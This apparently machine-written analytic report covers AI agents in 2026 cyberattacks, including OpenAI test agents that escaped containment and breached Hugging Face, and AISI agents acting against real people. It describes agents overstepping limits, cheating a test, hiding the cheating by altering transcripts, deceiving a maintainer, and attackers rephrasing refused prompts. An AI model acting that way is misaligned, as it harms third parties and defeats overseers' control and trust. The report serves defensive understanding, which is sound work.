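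Anthropic also had to correct its claim about speed. It first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The company treats the pace as proof that the AI was working independently, but an ordinary scanning program can also send several requests a second. Anthropic also calls the campaign an attack "without substantial human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with the human approvals it describes.

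None of this is a reason to doubt that the campaign happened. Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude, which outside investigators rarely can, so what it reported about the model's actions is probably the most reliable part of its account. But it couldn't see what the attackers did without Claude, and it has an interest in presenting its model as powerful and its detection as good.

### Criminals who delegate the work

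A criminal who broke into at least 14 companies between February and June 2026 probably intervened more often than the spies did, but was much less skilled. ExtraHop's *AI cyberattacks in 2026* reports that this attacker ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a compromised server. Researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions and described the prompts as vague and low-skill. The agents did the reconnaissance, wrote exploits, collected credentials and removed data. When an agent refused a request, the attacker rephrased it.

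*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that the attacker left serious gaps in the operation despite using agents. An agent can apparently supply the skill to break into a company without supplying the judgement to avoid exposure afterwards.

#### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an agent carried out much of a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig named JadePuffer. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, the AI tool that also featured in the Fudan test. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent moved laterally, worked out in 31 seconds why a login had failed, and encrypted 1,342 configuration items without saving the decryption key.

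Without the key, the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The agent completed the immediate task but overlooked the purpose of the attack. A person who had run such a scheme before would be unlikely to forget the key, because victims have no reason to pay once word gets out that payment doesn't work.

People chose the victim, deployed the agent and provided the infrastructure, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026). CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* adds that the agent didn't accomplish every step. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, also said that a human had organised the attack, according to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. These accounts are more careful than The Next Web's headline, which said that there had been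 "no human at the keyboard".

#### The autumn campaigns

Starting on 25 September 2026, a single hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites over several weeks. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the home-appliance maker SharkNinja. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the hacker did no further work after launching the agents and spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude models.

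That comes to about $4 per website and $50 per successful breach. The agents broke into roughly one company for every twelve websites they attacked, a much lower rate than the best models achieved in the Fudan test, where every server had a serious flaw. But an 8% success rate at $4 per attempt is good enough for a criminal who doesn't care which companies are breached.

The $50 excludes the hacker's time, any equipment and the work of turning access into money. The breaches may also have given very different levels of access. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) describes them as breaches of company websites, and controlling a website can give little control over the company's network.

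In October, an agent attacked the AI coding platform OpenCode, whose founder said the agent had been trying to get in "non-stop" for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of OpenCode's users and spent those users' money. Forlini reports that some people lost as much as $1,700.

Other reports from that autumn suggest that such attacks are becoming more common. *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (OECD, 2026) summarises a Google warning that attackers increasingly use agents for credential theft, supply-chain attacks and extortion. In November, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a study that reached a similar conclusion about criminals.

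Figures for speed, number of agents and losses are a poor guide to how much the agents decided. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal's multi-agent system, but fixed code can also collect credentials very quickly, as Shai-Hulud did. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports 44 agents, but these can be one model given 44 roles. CybersecAsia lists the $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, but that figure doesn't show how much of the work people did. In some cases AI only assisted. India's cyber agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attackers who abused trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized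 Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

### The campaign against Taiwan's government

A suspected China-linked operator used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government in twelve waves from 1 to 4 July 2026. Starting from a single government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the operation then spread to the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government suppliers and a government email system.

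Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* says the system ran up to eight sub-agents and used two open-source frameworks. One was OpenClaw, the assistant that the AgentWorm researchers had infected in their tests. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the case on 13 August, but the details come from the security company Dream.

The agents spread much further from their first foothold than the JadePuffer agent is known to have done, mostly through connections between organisations that dealt with one another. They don't seem to have needed new kinds of attack. In the three incidents of 2026 that Softprom reviewed, including this one, the agents used old, well-known weaknesses and mostly failed where systems had current patches and proper authentication. Softprom sells security products, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found the same reliance on familiar weaknesses in the attacks it has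 seen since September.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and, from 8 July, could reach the public internet. Several of them reasoned that Hugging Face, which no person had chosen as a target, might host material that would help them pass the test.

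They then crossed four trust boundaries, points at which one system accepts something from another.

Hugging Face treats anyone who holds a user's access token as that user. On 10 July, an agent found 14 of these tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that they allowed uploads.

The second was between uploaded data and the servers that process it. Hugging Face's production servers automatically open the datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers reveal its credentials. That afternoon, agents began running commands on the servers, and according to OpenAI they ran code on 41 of them.

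The third boundary separated those workers from the rest of the company. The workers held production credentials, which other Hugging Face systems accepted as proof that a request was legitimate. Over the next two days the agents collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories, the company's private network and its messaging service.

The last boundary was around the internal clusters, groups of machines that Hugging Face manages together. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used one of the stolen credentials to list about 54 possible destinations, and it gained administrator-level access to one cluster. Early the next day, agents started highly privileged software in two other connected clusters. They had gone from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's report is not quite consistent about the first cluster, since one passage describes the access there as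 limited to reading an inventory.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the proposal was closed without reaching any live system. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

Most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. The agents were also fairly cautious. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), found that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud in a mode that only simulates the result.

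The attack also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, its agents entered four accounts on four public services. The agents also took over an unprotected application a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They did not compromise Modal's own platform.

#### What the agents reused from one another

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but they communicated through an improvised message board. Redwood Research and METR investigated the incident. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them to cooperate on cheating in the test itself.

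The 14 user tokens went onto the board, where agents working on other tasks picked them up. The first production credentials were also on the board less than half an hour after the server revealed them. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read ten protected rows of a test dataset without breaking into anything itself, using a shared credential from another agent's break-in.

Several agents also reused the trick that had made the first server reveal its credentials. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the later command-running attack on a different worker. The credentials it stole let it read information about that one machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for anything beyond that.

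Some agents used other agents' results without contacting a production server. The compromised workers had uploaded their findings to a public dataset, and an agent on a separate task read them there. This makes it hard to say what one agent could have done alone. It also supports the idea from the shared-memory tests that credentials are the most useful thing copies can share.

Agents can use what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut off access, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material from the earlier activity inside OpenAI's systems. They used it to regain administrator access to the service that had hosted the message board.

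#### When each company noticed

| 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it and resume cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter production systems; the company detects them and cuts off access | |
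| 16 July | Announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19–20 July | Tells OpenAI it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Investigates a new alert, finds Hugging Face credentials and stops the test |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts and connects related ones. The company then used agents to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days it would normally expect. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of this work because the log was full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

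The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday and kept working through Sunday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI connected the two events twelve days after its agents had reached the internet. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they were already cancelled. By then, OpenAI's agents had also broken into part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

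OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI now knows what to look for. The June alert also reached people, who let the test continue even after tracing the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network.

#### What the case proves

The intrusion shows that agents can get from exposed user credentials to a real company's internal clusters with no person choosing the target or the steps. Nobody had planted the flaws they used, and Hugging Face had staff and software looking for intruders. AISI's ranges and the Toronto network had no defenders responding to the attack, so tests there could not show whether agents can succeed against active defenders.

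The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Hugging Face is a single victim, and its business requires it to open files from strangers. The agents also tried other attacks that failed, and OpenAI gives no success rate. The same agents might have had much more trouble with a bank that accepts no uploaded datasets, or they might have found another weakness there.

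The agents' goal, getting answers to a test called ExploitGym, was also unusual. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which probably made this behaviour more likely.

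A criminal's agents would need no such history, since the criminal can tell them to attack. They might also do far more damage, for example by encrypting Hugging Face's data or putting malicious code into the models that its users download. Agents looking for test answers had no reason to do either.

Few criminals could reproduce these conditions, however. The agents ran in great numbers on OpenAI's computers and at its expense. An unreleased model did most of the work, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In preliminary tests, adding the harness and instructions that OpenAI gives its coding customers could reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. This is reassuring about accidents involving ordinary customers, but less so about criminals, because they would write their own instructions.

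The agents also did not spread as a worm, as far as anyone has reported. Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as "self-migrating", but that refers to the channel for sending commands. The agents left a small control program on Hugging Face's workers to fetch commands and return results, while the models themselves stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore end the attack by stopping its own test, whereas a worm like the Toronto one could continue on captured hardware.

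OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### The UK institute's 19 actions

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to escape. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters.

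The institute ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine runs, about a fifth of its total, but those runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-scope actions belonged to a single line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The nine runs may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour unprompted.

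In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people messages and files containing code, to get them or their AI coding tools to run it. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

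AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team contained the incident within about an hour and found no resulting real-world harm. In several cases, though, the agent failed only because someone was alert.

The rules were less clear than the word "unsanctioned" suggests. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but never explained how they were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it thought they were part of the exercise.

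As in the incident at OpenAI, a hard task, a persistent model and leftovers from earlier agents led to attacks nobody had asked for. These attacks achieved much less, however. AISI reports no break-ins at companies, and the agents' most ambitious plan depended on deceiving a person, who wasn't fooled.

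## How defences limit an attack agent

Hugging Face failed to keep OpenAI's agents out, but it noticed them, cut off their access and replaced credentials they had stolen. An intrusion takes several steps, and interrupting any one of them may stop it. An attack agent is harder to stop because it can look for another way to complete a step that fails.

Few tests directly measure how attack agents fare against defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack agent against simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, which is well behind today's best models. The defender had administrator access, and on the two most realistic networks it also had a map and a 30-minute head start. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, which sell products of this kind.

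### Patching and removing software

A patch closes one way to get onto a host or to gain administrator control of it. Removing a program that the host doesn't need closes every way in through that program, including those that rely on flaws nobody has found yet. For this reason, Guan and colleagues recommend keeping the number of software components on each host small.

An agent blocked by a patch can try a weakness that patches don't fix. On a simulated network of 30 hosts, an agent got onto ten web servers through an old flaw, then tried two published exploits to gain administrator control. Both failed because the hosts were patched against them. The agent then tried a default password, which worked.

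On a simulated technology company's network, the same agent took over 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered without exploiting any software flaws. It used default passwords, reused passwords and the administrators' own tools, so patching every machine would not have stopped it.

Fixing some hosts also achieves little if others have the same weakness. On a six-host network, a defender secured one of two identical web servers, but the attacker got in through the other and retrieved four of the six "flags", pieces of data the researchers had placed as targets. On the larger network, securing one of the ten web servers reduced the attacker's total from 20 flags to 18.

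The intrusions Softprom reviewed mostly failed against systems that had both current patches and proper authentication. After two models solved Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### Credentials that expire and open little

At the invented company, segmentation couldn't protect the customer database because the web server needed to reach the file server. A narrower credential, one that let the web server add new backups but not read old ones, could have protected it. The agent would then have needed another credential to take a copy of the database.

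Sharing one credential between machines helps an attacker spread. On a simulated military network, the attacker cracked one administrator password that gave it access to six hosts it had been unable to enter. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the shared password the most damaging weakness in that scenario.

Making credentials expire quickly stops an agent from using those it finds in old files or backups, but gives less protection against an agent that uses them immediately, as the Shai-Hulud worm did.

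The technology company's network provides the best measurement of what changing passwords can achieve. When the defender replaced the passwords of every account on the company's Windows network, the attacker needed 12 hours and 9 minutes to take control of that network, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes when nobody resisted. The attacker also took over 6 hosts instead of 11. The researchers attribute the delay mainly to the new passwords, though the defender also blocked the attacker's address.

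The attacker still won, because the defender had left the default password on the company's monitoring system. That system had recorded the defender's commands, including one that contained a new administrator password. A human security team could easily have made the same mistake.

### Segmentation

Segmentation limits where an agent can go from a host it controls. The agent can still use any connection the company has left open for its own work, or look for a machine that administrators use to reach every segment.

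Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments but did not test this on FakeCorp. Results from the 30-host network hint at the effect. Its ten databases were in a separate segment that the agent could enter only through one service. With no defender present, the agent took over all 20 hosts outside that segment but did not find the service during its one-hour session. It might have found it with more time.

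Segmentation failed in other networks in the same study. The six-host network also had separate segments, but login keys stored on the web servers opened all four databases. The technology company had seven segments, and the attacker crossed them by taking over a security tool that could run commands on every machine.

Segmentation could also stop copies of a worm like Toronto's from planning. A copy on a printer has to query a model running elsewhere, which it may be unable to do if rules stop the printer from starting connections to other machines.

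### Monitoring

Each failed attack gives a monitoring system another chance to detect the agent. The Toronto agents made about 44 failed attempts to take over hosts in an average run. If a monitoring system had a 5% chance of flagging each failure, independently of the others, it would flag at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%.

However, monitoring must be set up to detect the right things. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers let models attack a test copy of its cloud platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one, which also had sensors on the hosts, flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to use credentials.

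Ordinary activity also sets off alarms. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports security events on a simulated network even when no agents were active. The simulated employees were so careless that the researchers considered them one of the biggest threats to the network and switched off their careless behaviour, which a real company can't do. A technical error also kept the defence from seeing any connections between network segments.

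Future agents may be less noisy than those tested so far. Better models fail less often, so they would make less noise even if nobody tried to hide them. Halving an agent's failures from 44 to 22 would reduce its chance of triggering the same monitoring system from 90% to 68%. Guan and colleagues also warn that their worm left traces because they chose not to conceal it.

Agents sometimes try to hide what they have done without being told to. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate, and they altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Irregular's tests suggest that even GPT-6 Astra is still weak at concealment.

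### Isolating compromised hosts

An alert helps only if a person or program acts on it. On the simulated military network, the defender received 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and, within another 16 minutes, had blocked the attacker's address across the outer defences. The attacker kept trying to get in for six more hours but did not take over any hosts.

In that case the attacker was still outside. An agent that already controls hosts is harder to remove, because it may have copied passwords that still work elsewhere. Defenders have to cancel those passwords, disconnect the host and find every copy of the agent, since one they miss could start the spread again. Speed matters less against a slow worm, and the epidemic model suggests that removing each Toronto copy within about 35 hours would have stopped the outbreak from growing.

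Automatic isolation is faster than waiting for staff, but it can fail or do damage. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation*, some defensive commands never ran because the system's queue was full, although the researchers had assumed every command would succeed. One AI defender in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues changed the login settings on its own machine and locked itself out for the rest of the exercise.

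In the same study, defenders on the 30-host network stopped the attacker completely by blocking nearly all connections, which made every server unreachable. The researchers scored the defenders on flags, not on whether the servers remained usable. An online shop defended this way would keep its data safe but couldn't serve customers until someone restored the connections.

### AI defenders

The table compares what the attacker achieved with and without a defender. One defender ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on alias2-mini, a small model that Alias Robotics designed for companies to run on their own hardware.

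| Network | Defender | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosts | Either model, on one web server | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags |
| Six hosts | Either model, controlling every host | 6 of 6 flags | None |
| 30 hosts | Either model, on one web server | 20 of 30 flags | 18 flags |
| 30 hosts | Either model, controlling every host | 20 of 30 flags | None |
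| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 11 hosts in 4 h 11 min | 6 hosts in 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 hosts in 4 h 11 min | 11 hosts in 4 h 45 min |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 16 hosts in about 48 h | None in 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 hosts in about 48 h | None in 4 h 39 min |

The 0–55% in Alias Robotics' blog post is the share of its original success that the attacker kept, since 6 hosts are 55% of 11. This range covers only the more successful defences. When a defender protected a single web server, the attacker kept 67% of its flags on the small network and 90% on the large one. Against alias2-mini at the technology company, the attacker lost none of its original success.

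The military result is also weaker than it looks because the defended runs were short. They lasted less than seven hours, while the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions without a defender, and in the first of those sessions it took only three hosts in a little over four hours. The researchers stopped the defended runs because the attacker was no longer making progress, but it had also stalled in some of the undefended sessions.

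In the alias2-mini run, the defender put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the successful defence mainly to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins that were already in place. These precautions had not stopped an undisturbed attacker with more time, but in this run they held for an afternoon with almost no help from the AI defender.

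Results from the smaller networks are stronger evidence for AI defenders. alias2-mini retrieved no flags when attacking these networks, but it defended them as well as Opus did. Securing known machines with an administrator's password seems to require less skill than breaking into unfamiliar ones. Defence can also be very cheap, as one Opus defender controlling all 30 hosts cost $1.31 in model use, compared with $63 for a separate defender on each host.

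#### Finding flaws and reading alerts

Defenders can also use agents to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI's cloud exercise lasted two weeks and used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. For under £150, one model found a five-step route from an ordinary researcher's access to other users' data. AISI's engineers doubted that a routine review would have found this route.

The human work cost more. Models that only read the source code reported the most "high" and "critical" problems, but many were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. The institute's most experienced engineers had to sort them, so this method used the most staff time, although it was the easiest to start. Letting agents try to exploit the weaknesses produced more conclusive results.

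Agents can also sort alerts, and they helped Hugging Face detect its intruders, but the agents' conclusions need checking. The outside investigators of that incident relied heavily on AI to read the large amount of material, and Axios reports that their agents sometimes missed evidence or gave wrong answers confidently.

### Whether repairs keep up with discovery

Finding flaws more easily helps defenders only if they can repair them. OpenAI's agents confirmed 948 privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel in a single run. If one developer needed a working day to review each patch, reviewing them all would take about four years. More developers and AI-written patches would shorten that, but the owners of Linux machines would still have to install the patches.

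The available figures suggest that installing patches is the slower part. The median repair time in Verizon's 2025 data was 32 days, while the Toronto worm took five days to reach half of its network. A company that repairs at that speed can't stop an outbreak already inside its network by patching, and has to rely on isolating hosts. These figures predate the large-scale discovery of flaws by AI, so they can't show whether repair has since sped up or fallen further behind.

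A burst of new patches may make slow organisations less safe, because every flaw that AI finds and a developer fixes becomes a publicly known flaw (a one-day) on machines that haven't installed the fix. Organisations that patch within hours benefit, but a hospital whose equipment runs an unsupported version of Windows is exposed to more published flaws and gets no patches for them.

Such organisations depend on the other defences. They can keep an old machine off the internet, put it in a network segment where it can reach only the one or two systems it needs, and remove any administrator passwords stored on it. Many organisations could patch more than they do, though. When WannaCry hit England's health service in 2017, a patch that would have stopped it was available for most of the infected devices.

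### Controls on the model

An AI company can also act against attackers who use its models. CTC Sentinel (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface. Because every request passes through the developer's computers, the developer can train the model to refuse, block dangerous requests with separate filters, close suspicious accounts and decide who gets access.

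These controls work only partly. OpenAI's default filters stopped most of GPT-5.5's ExploitGym attempts at the start. But the 2025 spies got Claude to help by posing as security testers, and Anthropic closed their accounts only after some break-ins had succeeded. Strict refusals also hurt defenders. Anthropic's models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, for example.

When a downloaded model runs on the attacker's own hardware, its developer can't see requests or close an account. The model may still refuse requests, but anyone who has its weights can change those weights to remove the refusals. CTC Sentinel reports that "abliterated" open-weight models, which people have altered in this way, had almost no safeguards in a pilot test, though the test was about terrorism rather than hacking.

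Many attackers wouldn't need to modify the model. NIST found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. AISI then tested K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the hacking tasks, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to act before release. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, tried to remove some of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot saw this ability rise as training continued and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

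Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills with its own test, which used recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the agent chose, with standard defences switched on. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

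If the three attempts were independent, these scores would mean that each attempt succeeded about 54% of the time without the cuts and 43% with them. At 43%, an attacker could make up the loss by making five attempts instead of three, which would succeed at least once 94% of the time. This calculation overstates the benefit of retrying, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly at the same obstacle, but more attempts would probably recover some of the difference.

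The cuts probably had limited effect because exploiting a flaw uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find out why it crashes and test a change can do much of the work of an attack without training on attacks. Removing those skills too would make the model much less useful to its customers.

AISI reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures than AISI's early ones (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Martin reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, but anyone has been able to download a comparable model since November.

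Developers can also delay a release. Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws using models that are already available, but the developer can't recall the weights after releasing them.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. K3.1 Pro is built on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1,400 GB of memory, or eighteen 80 GB GPUs. A worm is unlikely to find that many in an ordinary office. A criminal could rent eighteen A100 GPUs for roughly $18–36 an hour, but the rental company could close the account.

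### Who gains more

Guan and colleagues think that agents give attackers an advantage. Their worm would spread on stolen hardware at almost no cost per victim, while every organisation has to pay for its own repairs and monitoring. AISI calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, warn in an open letter that the world has only a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread and sophisticated attacks, according to Axios.

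Moonshot argues in favour of open models by saying that they help defenders, for example by letting small teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect each improvement in attacking to bring an equal one in defending, because both sides use the same models. They cite an earlier study of contests in which agents attacked and defended simultaneously, which found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. But every such contest has a defender who starts on time, while many organisations have nobody defending them.

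According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the outcome depends on who controls the agents. Both sides can name agents that found real flaws, so they disagree mostly about what happens after a flaw is found.

Much depends on whether defenders can use their head start. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and K3.1 Pro's weights appeared about five months later, so organisations with access to Mythos 5 had that long to find and fix flaws before an equal model was free to download. That is ample time for an organisation that repairs flaws in 32 days, but it does not help with the flaws that organisations leave open all year, which were nearly half of those in Verizon's figures.

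The two sides also make different assumptions about how many flaws remain. If agents can find only a limited number in a product, defenders could eventually remove most of them, unless new code adds flaws as fast as agents find them. A second search of the Linux kernel by a better model would test whether the number is limited. Finding few new flaws of the same kind would make the defenders' view look much stronger.

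Agents could well do more good than harm for a company that patches within hours and has someone watching its network. For everyone else, they probably help attackers more at present, because downloading a capable model takes far less time than replacing old equipment and finding every reused password.
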